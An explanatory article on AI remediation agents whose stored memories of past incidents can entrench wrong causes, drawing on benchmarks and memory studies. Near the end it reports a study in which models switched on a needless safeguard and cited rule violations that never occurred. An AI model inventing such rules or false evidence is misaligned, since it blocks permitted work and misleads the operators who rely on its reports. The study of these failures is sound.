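# How remediation agents that learn from their own fixes can entrench wrong causal beliefs

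## What a remediation agent remembers and how it reuses it

A remediation agent is an AI system that investigates failures in running software and proposes or carries out fixes. It is built around a large language model that uses tools to query a service's logs, read its source code, look up recent changes and, where the operator allows it, restart a component or submit a code change. Vendors tend to sell these products as "SRE agents", after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Since late 2025, several vendors have added persistent memory, a store that the agent writes to after one investigation and reads from in later ones.

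An agent's memory saves work but can also preserve mistakes. If the agent credits a recovery to the wrong cause and stores that explanation, later investigations start from it, and their records may seem to confirm it. Entrenchment occurs when reusing a wrong explanation keeps producing records that support it.

An incident is a period in which a service fails or degrades and someone or something must respond. Responders work from telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and request traces that a running system emits. They look for the root cause, the fault without which the incident would not have happened, but they usually need a mitigation sooner. A mitigation is any action that restores service, whether or not it removes the root cause. For example, restarting a program that leaks memory restores service, but the leak is still in the code and memory will fill up again.

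### Why operators want a memory

Microsoft handles over a hundred thousand service alerts a month, according to Genkin (2025) in *The Future of AI*, and its engineers have long recorded what they learn from them in troubleshooting guides. A guide lists the symptoms of a known failure, the queries that confirm it and the steps that resolve it. Microsoft has more than 50,000 of these guides, and more than 60,000 people use them each month, according to Walia (2026) in *FixItFlow*. The right guide can cut a three-hour mitigation to fifteen minutes, according to *TSG Suggester* (2026), and diagnosis takes more of that time than the fix. But people write the guides by hand, and Genkin describes them as often outdated, incomplete or hard to find. Senior engineers carry much of the knowledge missing from the guides in their heads, but they can't be on every call, as Microsoft notes in its documentation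 on root cause analysis.

Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Long Game* that an agent without memory takes as long over its hundredth incident on a system as over its first. Yet many failures share causes, such as a misconfigured environment variable or two services that start in the wrong order. The team gave its own agent, the Self-Defining Operator, written post-mortems and ran it on SREGym, a benchmark for diagnosing and mitigating faults. Mean time to resolution fell by 38 percent. The post-mortems came from an earlier run over the same benchmark, so the agent already had notes on the faults it met. The result is therefore a fair measure of how much memory helps when failures recur, but it doesn't show whether memory helps with new ones.

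### The cycle, and two kinds of record

When an alert fires, the agent gathers telemetry, forms hypotheses and tests them, then proposes or applies a fix. Once the conversation ends or the service looks healthy, a model writes a record of what happened. When another alert fires, the agent searches the stored records and adds what it finds to the model's context (the text the model works from) before investigating. The model itself doesn't change. Everything the agent learns is in the stored records, which people can read and edit.

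An episode is the stored record of one investigation, including what the agent observed, what it did and what followed. A lesson is a general rule or summary that a model infers from one or more episodes. In an example from Li and colleagues, a post-mortem records that a service crashed because its database had a misconfigured port. It contributes to a line in the agent's operations summary saying that services often fail because of wrong connection endpoints, so the agent should verify ports and hostnames against the deployment manifest, the file that describes how to run the application. An engineer can check the post-mortem against that day's logs, but not the summary line, which refers to no particular day and will be applied to many more incidents. A learned pattern is any stored claim that links a symptom to a cause and a fix, and it can be either an episode or a lesson.

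### What deployed systems store

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for systems on its cloud, identifies root causes and suggests or executes mitigations, according to Microsoft's *What is SRE Agent?*. Microsoft introduced the agent's memory in December 2025 and had turned it on by default for new agents by March 2026 (dchelupati, 2026, *Azure SRE Agent Now Builds Expertise Like Your Best Engineer*). After a conversation has been inactive for thirty minutes, the agent evaluates it and writes a "session insight". The table shows the sample entries in Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* alongside the uses listed in Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview*.

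| Field | Sample entry | Use in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | HTTP 503 errors, memory at 95% | Recognise similar problems |
| Steps that worked | Scaled up App Service SKU | Suggest "proven resolution paths" |
| Root cause | Memory leak in deployment v2.3 | Get to likely causes faster |
| Pitfalls | Restarting didn't help | Avoid repeating mistakes |

Together, the sample entries show how a mitigation can be stored as a solution. Scaling up the SKU (the size of machine the customer rents) gives a leaking program more memory to fill but doesn't fix the leak. The agent still records scaling up as the step that worked, and a later session may offer it as proven, although the evidence is the agent's own evaluation of a single conversation.

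At launch, each insight also carried an investigation quality score from 1 to 5. The score rated completeness (Kovacevic, 2025, *Never Explain Context Twice*), so a thorough investigation that settled on the wrong cause could still score well. By June 2026, Microsoft's *Review agent insights in Azure SRE Agent* listed a timeline, a qualitative evaluation and "derived learning" of up to two reusable investigation patterns per session, but no 1 to 5 score. The general memory page still refers to evaluation scores.

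Azure's agent also produces lessons. A background service periodically merges past conversations and incidents into what Microsoft calls operational insights, and the agent maintains topic files, including one for debugging. Few people see most of this as it happens. Microsoft tells customers that the agent benefits from session insights whether or not anyone reviews them. According to *The Agent that investigates itself* (sanchitmehta, 2026), the product's engineers could at one stage review fifty investigation threads a week while the agent handled ten thousand.

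Observe, a monitoring company that now trades as Observe by Snowflake, has a smaller design. Its AI SRE assistant saves short, self-contained notes during or after a conversation. Observe's *AI SRE persistent memories* gives an example in which the assistant recalls last week's root cause for high CPU on a server and skips the exploratory phase. Other notes record dead ends ("ruled out Kafka partition imbalance") or mark certain errors as a known false alarm. A wrong note of that sort would be hard to catch, because its effect is that a query never gets run. Observe limits the damage by keeping memories per user, whereas Azure shares them across the whole team, and by leaving the feature off until the user enables it. Observe made the feature available to all customers in May 2026 (Observe, 2026) and repaired it for its Canadian region in August (Observe, 2026). PagerDuty, which sells incident-response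 software, took a different approach. Its *SRE Agent Memory API now Generally Available* (2026) describes an interface, released in March 2026, through which teams can view, edit or redact what the agent has stored about each service.

The third design starts from people's records. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent that Microsoft runs in production for its cloud databases. It is named after the designated responsible individual, Microsoft's term for an on-call engineer. A set of language-model agents turned a year of tickets from more than 1,300 incidents, along with the engineers' notes and queries, into a graph of over 10,000 nodes. Some nodes are problems and others are actions, and typed links show when one problem causes another, one action leads to the next, or an action resolves a problem. During an incident, the agent retrieves the relevant part of the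 graph, picks promising actions and runs read-only queries against the telemetry. Engineers can edit the graph directly, and the next run uses the correction.

The "resolves" links matter most because each one is a claim that a fix worked, but they are also the links that the extraction gets wrong most often. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026), a fuller account of the approach, compares the extracted links with experts' hand annotations of 30 tickets. "Causes" links scored 0.98 and "resolves" links 0.86 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of extracted links that are right with the share of true links that were found. Even a perfect score would only mean that the graph matched the tickets, so if an engineer credited the wrong fix, the graph would contain the same error.

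### How an old entry reaches a new investigation

The most common method is to search by similarity. A model converts each stored text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The agent also converts the new symptoms into an embedding and retrieves the closest entries. Azure's manual search command, for instance, uses the five closest matches. When an incident involves a particular resource, such as one web application, the agent puts past sessions on that resource first.

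Similar wording is a poor guide to a shared cause. sanchitmehta gives the example of "KV cache regression" and "prompt prefix instability", two phrases that an embedding may place far apart although they describe one causal chain. Embeddings also place incidents with the same symptoms but different causes close together, which is at least as awkward for a remediation agent. Microsoft's team also found that its first memory was circular, because a limited agent was learning from its own limited sessions. The team replaced the search over past sessions with the topic files, which the model opens and follows as it needs them. sanchitmehta reports better accuracy but gives no separate figure for the memory. The current documentation describes both the files and a search over past incidents. The system loads one file, a summary of about 2,000 characters, at the start of every conversation without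 retrieval, so any error in it is present in every investigation.

GraphMind uses score and recency as well as similarity. The idea comes from ant trails, which strengthen with traffic and fade without it. Every node and link starts with the same weight. After each run, the system computes a quality score between 0 and 1 from three parts: a language model's judgement of usefulness, how well the evidence supports the conclusions, and the user's rating, which takes precedence if given. If the score is at least 0.8, the system divides it by the number of steps and adds the result to the weight of every node and link on the path, so a five-step run that scores 0.9 adds 0.18 to each. A run that scores below 0.8 neither adds nor subtracts weight.

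The next search starts from similar nodes and follows links at random, with odds that depend on the logarithm of one plus the link's weight. At the simplest setting, a link of weight 3 is twice as likely to be chosen first as a link of weight 1. The system favors recent experience by shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction at regular intervals. If that fraction were 10 percent, for example, an unused link would keep about 35 percent of its weight after ten intervals. A bad path therefore loses weight only through this decay, while a path that keeps scoring well gains weight, whatever the reason for the good scores.

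Reinforcement had a modest measured benefit. Over 163 incidents, it cut the share of conclusions unsupported by executed queries from 10.5 to 7.8 percent, with overlapping confidence intervals. Query results can also support a plausible wrong diagnosis, so this is weak evidence about whether the agent got the cause right. Zhu and colleagues also had decay switched off when they observed the build-up of weights they report, so the value of forgetting remains untested. In their twelve-week field study, experts classified 62 conversations, of which 16 reached a definitive root cause and 44 produced useful evidence but no definitive cause.

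Designers must separately decide how much weight to give a retrieved entry. *Diviner* (2026), a diagnosis system for large-scale infrastructure, stores only reviewed incidents. A past match may suggest a hypothesis or a test, but only current evidence can support a finding. The workflow that dchelupati describes for Azure gives memory more weight. The agent recognises a recurrence, skips rediscovery, confirms that the issue is still in the code and fixes it. That confirmation works well when the fault is a line of code that someone can inspect, but many faults are of other kinds.

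### An invented example

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service reaches its database through a proxy, a program that keeps a limited pool of open database connections and lends them to requests. Checkout requests slow down and an alert fires. The agent queries the telemetry, finds every connection in use and requests waiting for one, and restarts the proxy. Latency, the time a request takes, returns to normal within minutes. After messages in the conversation stop, the agent stores the entry "exhausted database connections; restart the proxy".

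The true cause was a scheduled report job that ran heavy queries on the same database, over its own connection, and slowed every other query. Each checkout request then held its connection for longer, until the pool had none left. The pool really was exhausted, but as a result of the slowdown. The job finished on its own at about the time of the restart, so checkout would have recovered even if the agent had done nothing.

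This is misattribution, assigning the wrong cause to a recovery or a failure. The agent wrote the entry from real events, and nobody tried to mislead it. A reviewer would find little to object to, because the symptom occurred, the agent did restart the proxy, and latency recovered afterwards. In Azure's format, the restart would go under steps that worked and the exhausted connections under root cause. The report job would not appear, because the agent never looked for it.

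The job is still scheduled, and when it next runs, checkout slows down in the same way. The search returns the stored entry as a close match, so the agent begins the new investigation treating a full connection pool as the leading explanation and a restart as the proven fix.

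## Judging whether the fix caused the recovery

The checkout agent credits the restart because latency returned to normal minutes later. That recovery supports the agent's explanation only if it would have been less likely had the explanation been wrong. Often it would have been almost as likely, because services recover for many other reasons.

### Why a service can recover after the wrong fix

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that 19.7 percent of incidents cleared by themselves. These were real faults, but in some an automatic retry eventually succeeded, and in others the abnormal readings stopped. An agent that had restarted something a minute earlier would have had good reason to think the restart had worked.

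A fault that comes and goes can also make an ineffective fix look successful. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites, to an oversized configuration file. A database query regenerated the file every five minutes, and the result was good or bad depending on which part of a half-updated database cluster ran the query. The whole network therefore recovered and failed again by chance. Engineers spent an hour and a half investigating and trying mitigations such as limiting accounts. Prince doesn't report that any mitigation falsely appeared to work, but one applied just before a good file went out would have. Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on Cloudflare's infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time, and some engineers wrongly took this as a sign of an attack.

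Alerts make the problem worse because they fire when a measurement is unusually high, and such measurements tend to be followed by lower ones. Suppose latency crosses the alert threshold only in a service's worst one percent of minutes, mostly during short bursts of traffic. An agent that acts on every alert will then see an improvement after nearly every action, even if its actions do nothing. Alert rules usually require the condition to last for a while, which screens out the shortest bursts. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that keeps an agent on call through a long series of faults, uses rules that mostly wait one minute. A three-minute burst would still trigger them and then subside.

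Restarts are especially hard to interpret because they relieve many different faults. A restart frees leaked memory, drops stuck connections and clears queues of repeated requests. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a loop that restarts containers (packaged programs) regardless of the fault can clear the alert in 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, without fixing the defect. Aircraft mechanics face a similar difficulty when they replace a part and a workshop later finds that it was sound.

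Extra capacity hides causes in much the same way. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes an error that Anthropic's model Claude keeps making when it diagnoses the company's own outages. The servers that run Claude cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. When they lose the cache, they have to redo that work, and the graph shows requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude concludes that demand has outgrown capacity and recommends more servers. More servers would probably absorb the extra work, so adding them could seem to confirm the diagnosis. Palcuie has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. Writing the correction into Claude's instructions helps with this pattern, but Palcuie finds that Claude still confuses correlation with causation elsewhere.

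When several things change at once, a recovery has several possible causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints that the company's coding agent had become worse to three separate changes. Each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed one change on April 7 and fixed a bug in another on April 10, so if complaints had fallen the following week, either step could have been the cause. Two unrelated experiments had also hidden the bug from the engineers trying to reproduce it. During incidents, Palcuie finds it useful to ask Claude what changed in the relevant period, but has to stop it from announcing a root cause when it has found three possible ones.

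### How often a fix works after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym, the benchmark Li and colleagues used to test their agent's memory, scores diagnosis and repair separately, so its results show how often an agent succeeds at one and fails at the other. Each of its 90 problems injects faults into a live application on Kubernetes, a system that deploys and restarts containers across multiple machines. The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares this with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and which components it affects. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's scoring matched a human expert's 95 percent of the time. The agent then tries to repair the system without learning whether its diagnosis was right, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

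Clark and colleagues ran Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, and two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times in a quiet environment and three times with noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault. The first two columns of results below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from its success rates.

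| Agent and model | Noise | Repair rate after right diagnosis | Repair rate after wrong diagnosis | Share of successful repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.892 | 0.615 | 30% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.770 | 0.443 | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 0.679 | 0.217 | 32% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 0.699 | 0.246 | 36% |
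| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0.836 | 0.541 | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0.858 | 0.604 | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 0.762 | 0.346 | 16% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.775 | 0.391 | 26% |

In the top row, Stratus repaired the system in 78.5 percent of runs, and in 54.8 percent it both diagnosed the fault correctly and repaired it. In the other 23.7 percent, it repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis, and these runs make up 30 percent of its successful repairs. If an agent stored every successful repair with its first diagnosis, roughly a sixth to a third of its entries would name the wrong cause.

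That estimate could be too high, because the table uses each agent's first diagnosis and some agents corrected theirs during repair. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one, so it may have corrected many of the wrong diagnoses by the end. The averages barely differed with noise (1.61 and 1.55) or with Kimi K2.5, so repeated correction is a less likely explanation in those cases. Clark and colleagues also saw agents recognize a familiar symptom and apply an action that worked, without understanding the cause.

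Some of the wrong diagnoses were partly correct. In a metastable failure, a temporary overload starts a collapse that then sustains itself, for instance because thousands of requests time out and the application keeps retrying them. SREGym creates such failures by combining a misconfigured application with a resource limit. No agent identified both causes, but some restored service by correcting the configuration and restarting. An agent that saved such a case to memory would record only half the cause, alongside a fix that had worked.

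In production the estimate could just as easily be too low. SREGym's checker looks for the injected fault itself, whereas an agent on a real service sees only that its measurements look healthy again. The models in the table date from early 2026, and stronger ones would presumably diagnose more of the faults correctly. Their memories would then contain fewer wrong causes, but a recovery would be no better evidence of the cause than it is now.

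### What one recovery is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a recovery should change the checkout agent's confidence in its hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a defect stops the proxy from releasing connections, and the agent gives this a 30 percent chance before acting. If the hypothesis is true, the service recovers after a restart 90 percent of the time. If it's false, the service still recovers 60 percent of the time, because a slow job may finish, traffic may fall or the restart may clear a queue. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 90 and 60 is close to the gap in the top row of the table.

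In 100 such incidents, the proxy would be defective in 30, and 27 of those would recover. It would be sound in the other 70, and 42 of those would recover. The proxy is therefore defective in 27 of the 69 recoveries, or 39 percent. One successful restart raises the agent's belief that the proxy is defective from 30 to 39 percent, so the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Each recovery multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5:

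posterior odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.5ⁿ

where n is the number of independent recoveries. After three, the odds are about 1.45 to 1, a belief of 59 percent. It takes eight to get past 90 percent.

Those recoveries must be independent, though, and incidents on one system seldom are. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes incidents as "not independent draws" and adds that similar-looking ones can have unrelated causes. In the checkout example, the same report job causes every slowdown. If it always ends a few minutes after the alert, a restart will always seem to work, so the second and third recoveries add no evidence to the first. Belief should then stay at 39 percent, but an agent that counts the three successes separately will raise it to 59 percent.

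The agent would learn more from a failed restart than from a successful one. Only 3 of the 30 incidents with a defective proxy fail to recover, compared with 28 of the other 70, so one failure lowers the probability that the proxy was defective from 30 percent to about 10 percent. A memory that strengthened an entry after each recovery but never weakened it after a failure, much as GraphMind treats its run scores, would discard the more informative result.

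### A database blamed for a container's fault

In a case from a large commercial cloud provider, a wrong explanation was nearly stored. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents the case as an example of good practice by a human engineer. On June 15 the engineer received an alert about a service that had slowed down after a change. Active database sessions had fallen from 391 to 52, and the database was rejecting connections within about 40 milliseconds. The engineer concluded that a database fault was closing connections.

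Thirty minutes later, another engineer reported that fixing the database hadn't solved the problem. Further investigation found a different container whose processor use had risen from 1.6 to 98 percent, which slowed the services that depended on it. Everything recovered after a restart, and the engineer judged that the drop in database sessions was incidental. The engineer recorded how the slowdown had spread from the container and added a warning that session counts alone are unreliable. When an alert arrived for another service on June 21, the engineer checked container processor use early, found the saturated container and restarted it.

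Without the report from downstream, the record might well have linked falling sessions and rejected connections to a database fault, with the database repair as the remedy. Real, specific evidence supported that explanation. If the container's load had happened to subside during those thirty minutes, a recovery would have supported it too, and on June 21 the engineer would probably have started with the database. An agent that waits for thirty quiet minutes before writing its record, as Azure's does, could have stored the database explanation at about the moment the correction arrived.

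The corrected explanation is better supported, partly because the rival fix had failed, but it is incomplete because Huang and colleagues don't explain why the container's processor use rose. Both incidents ended with a restart. The appearance of a second saturated container six days later could mean that the lesson was right or that the restarts left some shared cause in place.

### When the diagnosis is right and the repair fails

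An agent can also reject a correct diagnosis because the repair didn't work. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues put agents in charge of a live application and inject around sixty faults over an hour, with several active at once. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. Every two minutes, the agent receives the alerts so far and can act. The benchmark scores agents separately on grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them. The best of ten methods located 49 percent of the faults, but none repaired more than 2.4 percent while they were active.

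In one run, a service failed because its deployment named a bad container image. Claude Code identified the failing service, then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. At minute 52 it tried the correct remedy, rolling the service back to its previous version, but the benchmark removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

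An agent keeping its own notes could have drawn two false conclusions from this. After the failed configuration changes, it might have concluded that the service was not at fault. After minute 54, it might have recorded that the rollback fixed the service. The rollback was the right remedy for that fault, but this recovery was not evidence of that. The benchmark avoids both mistakes by scoring location and repair separately. It credits a repair only if the symptom disappears and does not return before the benchmark's own clean-up, so a restart followed by a relapse gets no credit. A remediation agent could likewise record separate verdicts on the diagnosis and the fix in its memory.

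How much a failed repair counts against a diagnosis depends on how often repairs work when the diagnosis is right. The checkout calculation assumed they work nine times in ten. In SRE-Marathon, 44 of the 46 actions by one simple agent reached a service with an active fault but didn't repair it. The same agent repaired half the faults in shorter runs that had only five faults, each of which stayed active to the end unless repaired, though those runs also differed in other ways. When an agent is overloaded or short of time, a repair may fail mainly for that reason.

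### Checks and their cost in downtime

The ideal check would replay the incident without the fix. Tian and colleagues can do this because their benchmark reruns the same schedule of faults with nobody intervening. One of their baselines restarts, rolls back or scales services according to a fixed table. On average, it left users with 11 percent more failed or slow traffic than doing nothing, even though every fault in its runs eventually went away. Operators of a live service can't replay an incident, so they must use weaker comparisons.

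The quickest check is to write down a prediction before acting. If the checkout proxy fails to release connections, many of them should be idle, and the pool should fill again only gradually after a restart. If the database is slow, every connection should be busy with a query, and the pool should fill again within minutes of a restart if the database is still slow. Writing this down adds seconds of downtime. The agent should also save the list of open connections before restarting, because a restart erases it.

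The prediction has to come first because, as Clark and colleagues observed, an agent that has written down a candidate cause tends to read later evidence as support for it. Tian and colleagues' agent, ORBIT, has to name the expected effect of each tool call and the check that will confirm it. It stores a repair recipe only after the repaired incident passes validation. But ORBIT never carried out a repair in the main runs, so they don't show whether the rule helps.

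A prediction is most useful when rival causes would produce different results. In one SREGym problem, a service crashed because its database password was wrong, but agents often blamed a memory shortage. They had already seen that the service could reach the database over the network but failed to connect at the application level, which points to a login failure rather than a memory shortage. For checkout, it would be useful to list the queries the database is running, which would show the report job's heavy ones. If a test gives a certain result 90 percent of the time when the proxy is defective and 10 percent when it isn't, getting that result once would raise the agent's belief that the proxy is defective from 30 to 79 percent, more than five independent recoveries would. Looking before restarting prolongs the slowness by a minute or two, or less if the agent saves the data first and analyses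 it after the restart.

When several changes coincide, undoing them one at a time can show which one was responsible. Anthropic did this offline by removing lines from Claude Code's instructions and measuring the effect of each. A broader set of tests linked one line to a 3 percent drop in performance, without causing any downtime. During an outage, undoing all the changes together restores service sooner but leaves the cause unknown. Palcuie advises rolling back a suspect change if that is easy and checking whether errors fall. This is sensible as mitigation, but the agent shouldn't record the change as the cause in its memory just because service recovered.

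If the service runs as several copies, the agent can leave one untreated. With ten checkout proxies, it could restart nine and wait five minutes before restarting the tenth. A tenth of the traffic would stay slow during the wait, equivalent to thirty seconds of slowness for all traffic. If the untreated proxy recovers at the same moment as the rest, the restart probably wasn't the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because all ten share a database and restarting nine might relieve the tenth. Testing a fix on a small scale first gives similar evidence. Cloudflare's engineers had seen recovery with an older version of the configuration file by 14:24 and deployed it globally at 14:30. Errors continued until then, so Prince had better grounds for crediting the file than a single recovery would have given.

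Undoing the fix to see whether the fault returns means deliberately causing a second outage. Tian and colleagues use a version of this test to validate configuration faults for their benchmark. They introduce the bad setting, restore the good one, then repeat the whole test and count only the second result as evidence. An operator can confine the test to one copy of a live service. If the alert takes a minute to fire and restoring the fix takes two, that copy fails for about three minutes.

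Undoing a fix to see whether the problem returns works only for reversible fixes, such as configuration changes, rollbacks and added capacity, and not for restarts. It also tests whether the action helped more than it tests the explanation of why. If an operator moves a program that leaks memory back to a smaller machine, the errors will return, but they would also return if the real problem were heavy traffic.

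The last check is to wait and see whether the incident recurs. This needs no deliberate downtime, but if the fix was wrong, it can lead to another full incident. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) examined a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that 93.8 percent of those that recurred did so within 20 days. Even so, 20 days without a recurrence is fairly weak evidence that the fix worked, because many incidents never recur. Huang and colleagues cite a recurrence rate of 36.2 percent for incidents with troubleshooting guides. The two figures describe different sets of incidents, but combining them gives a rough estimate that only about a third of incidents would recur within 20 days if the fix had done nothing. Going 20 days without a recurrence would then multiply the odds that the fix worked by about 1.5, the same as one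 recovery in the checkout example.

Benchmarks differ in whether they wait after a fix before judging it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that InfraBench keeps the system under load or probes it periodically after a fix, and checks it again after a restart. It found no stated waiting period for SREGym.

The checkout agent could learn more from when the slowdown recurs than from the fact that it recurs. A restart removes neither a defect in the proxy nor the report job, so the slowdown should return under either explanation. A proxy that fails to release connections would fill its pool again at a pace that depends on traffic since the last restart, whereas the report job would fill it whenever the job is scheduled to run. An agent that records the time of each incident can distinguish the two without further disruption to users, provided that it marks its first explanation as provisional and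 doesn't learn a fix from a chance recovery.

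## Writing a lesson from an incident

The checkout agent has one recovery and one tentative explanation for it. Its stored entry, "exhausted database connections; restart the proxy", omits the doubt and turns a single event into an instruction. The agent's designer largely controls how this happens by deciding whether the model must write something after every incident, how to word the request, whether later incidents may change an old entry, and what test an entry must pass before other investigations use it. Researchers measured the effects of these choices in 2026, though mostly on tasks much simpler than an outage.

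### Lessons written after bad luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson written from a chance outcome changes a model's next decision. Each of 256 synthetic worlds had a recurring job, such as exporting data or rebuilding a search index, and two interchangeable tools for doing it. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent used one of the tools, and the experiment assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error that revealed nothing about the tool's condition.

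A model wrote a lesson from that run using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory method with one instruction for successful runs and another for failed ones. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It received the whole log, the earlier result and one memory item, either the lesson or an irrelevant fact about the job. The log and result already contained every observation in the lesson. Nakayashiki published the protocol before running it on 11 models, which gave 90,084 valid answers in total.

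After a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse one in 11.6 percent of runs when shown the lesson and in 0.4 percent when shown an irrelevant item instead. Both groups of runs included the failure, so the failure alone can't explain the difference. The lesson alone can't explain it either, because the rate was only 0.2 percent when the same lesson appeared beside a report that the better tool had succeeded.

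In one published example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That is sensible advice for the middle of a run, but in the next session the agent applied it to the start of a new run and opened with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 drew a different lesson from a failure in another world: "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)."

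Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. One added a three-sentence note asking the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome. The other replaced both instructions with one neutral instruction for successes and failures, which invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one.

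| Model | Original instructions | With the added note | Single neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
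| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

With an irrelevant item, Qwen chose the worse tool 4.3 percent of the time and the other ten models never did. Results varied so much between models that an operator who switches models should test the memory again. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the results don't show whether the weaker models write worse lessons or follow lessons less critically. The neutral instruction lowered the average most, but it changed two things at once, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

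Much of the effect depended on whether the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In the half of the worlds where it did, the lesson increased the rate of choosing the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points more after a failure than after a success. In the other half, the difference was 18.1 points. Choosing the worse tool is a clear error only when the log includes the statement, because otherwise a recent failure might mean that the tool is broken today.

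Remediation is usually more like the second half. If a rollback failed an hour ago because the deployment system was down, trying something else is reasonable. The rewritten instructions could therefore have a drawback that Nakayashiki didn't measure. Every failure in the study was temporary, so the results don't show whether a model allowed to answer "nothing needs to change" would still notice a tool that had really broken.

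### Lessons written after good luck

The checkout restart is the opposite case, a poor decision followed by a good outcome. Nakayashiki tested this in the same worlds by having the scripted agent use the worse tool and succeed. Models shown the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 0.4 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent when shown an irrelevant item. Good luck had an effect of 0.2 points (95 percent interval from -0.1 to 0.5), compared with 11.2 points overall for bad luck on the same measure. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a visible effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant item.

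This result is as informative as the one for failures. It counts against the simplest account of entrenchment, in which any lucky success becomes a bad habit, because a lucky success hardly carried over in these conditions. The log is the main reason to doubt that the same would happen in other conditions, since it gave the agent hundreds of trustworthy observations to weigh against the lesson. Suppose the log shows that the worse tool succeeded in 145 of 240 runs. One more success raises its success rate from 60.4 to 60.6 percent, which is no reason to prefer it to a tool that succeeds 84 percent of the time.

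A remediation agent has no log of causes, only its own past diagnoses, which came from the same kind of judgement as a new diagnosis. It could count how often service recovered after a restart, but even an accurate count would make restarts look effective without showing what was wrong.

The study's scripted agent gave no reason for using the worse tool, whereas a remediation agent's record would contain a persuasive one, such as a full connection pool. The study also measured which tool the model chose next, not what it believed about causes, and an agent could choose sensible actions and still store a false explanation.

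If a trustworthy record of base rates protected these models from being misled by lucky successes, a similar record might protect remediation agents too. An operator could, for instance, tell the agent how often a given alert clears when nobody acts. Nobody has tested this for remediation.

Both halves of the study share some limits. A session read one lesson, once, and named a tool without running it, so the results don't show what happens when lessons accumulate or compete in a search. The worlds were synthetic and offered only two choices. Each model wrote one lesson per case and gave one answer. Nakayashiki also did not test a memory item that restated the failure without giving advice, so part of the bad-luck effect may come from mentioning the failure twice.

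### Asking for a lesson that may not exist

Nakayashiki offers an untested explanation for the difference between good and bad luck. When a run fails, ReasoningBank prompts the model to work out why and how to prevent the failure, which assumes that the agent did something wrong even when the cause was a random error.

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) isolated this kind of assumption. The study showed five models the records of a simple board game and asked which safeguards to add to the software around the player. One safeguard blocked a "special-rule violation", which never occurred in these records, and every move was tagged as legal. In some records, a few games happened to repeat a square. When shown those records, the models switched on the useless safeguard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that a program could show were false. They never did so when the records contained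 no repeated squares. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the overall rate is weak evidence about models in general.

The invention occurred only when three conditions held at once: the pattern resembled a familiar rule, as repetition does in chess; the instruction presupposed failures; and the list of rules was open-ended. Three other patterns, which resembled no familiar rule, produced no cases in 180 runs. A neutral instruction reduced the count to 0 of 60, as did adding one sentence stating that the rules were complete.

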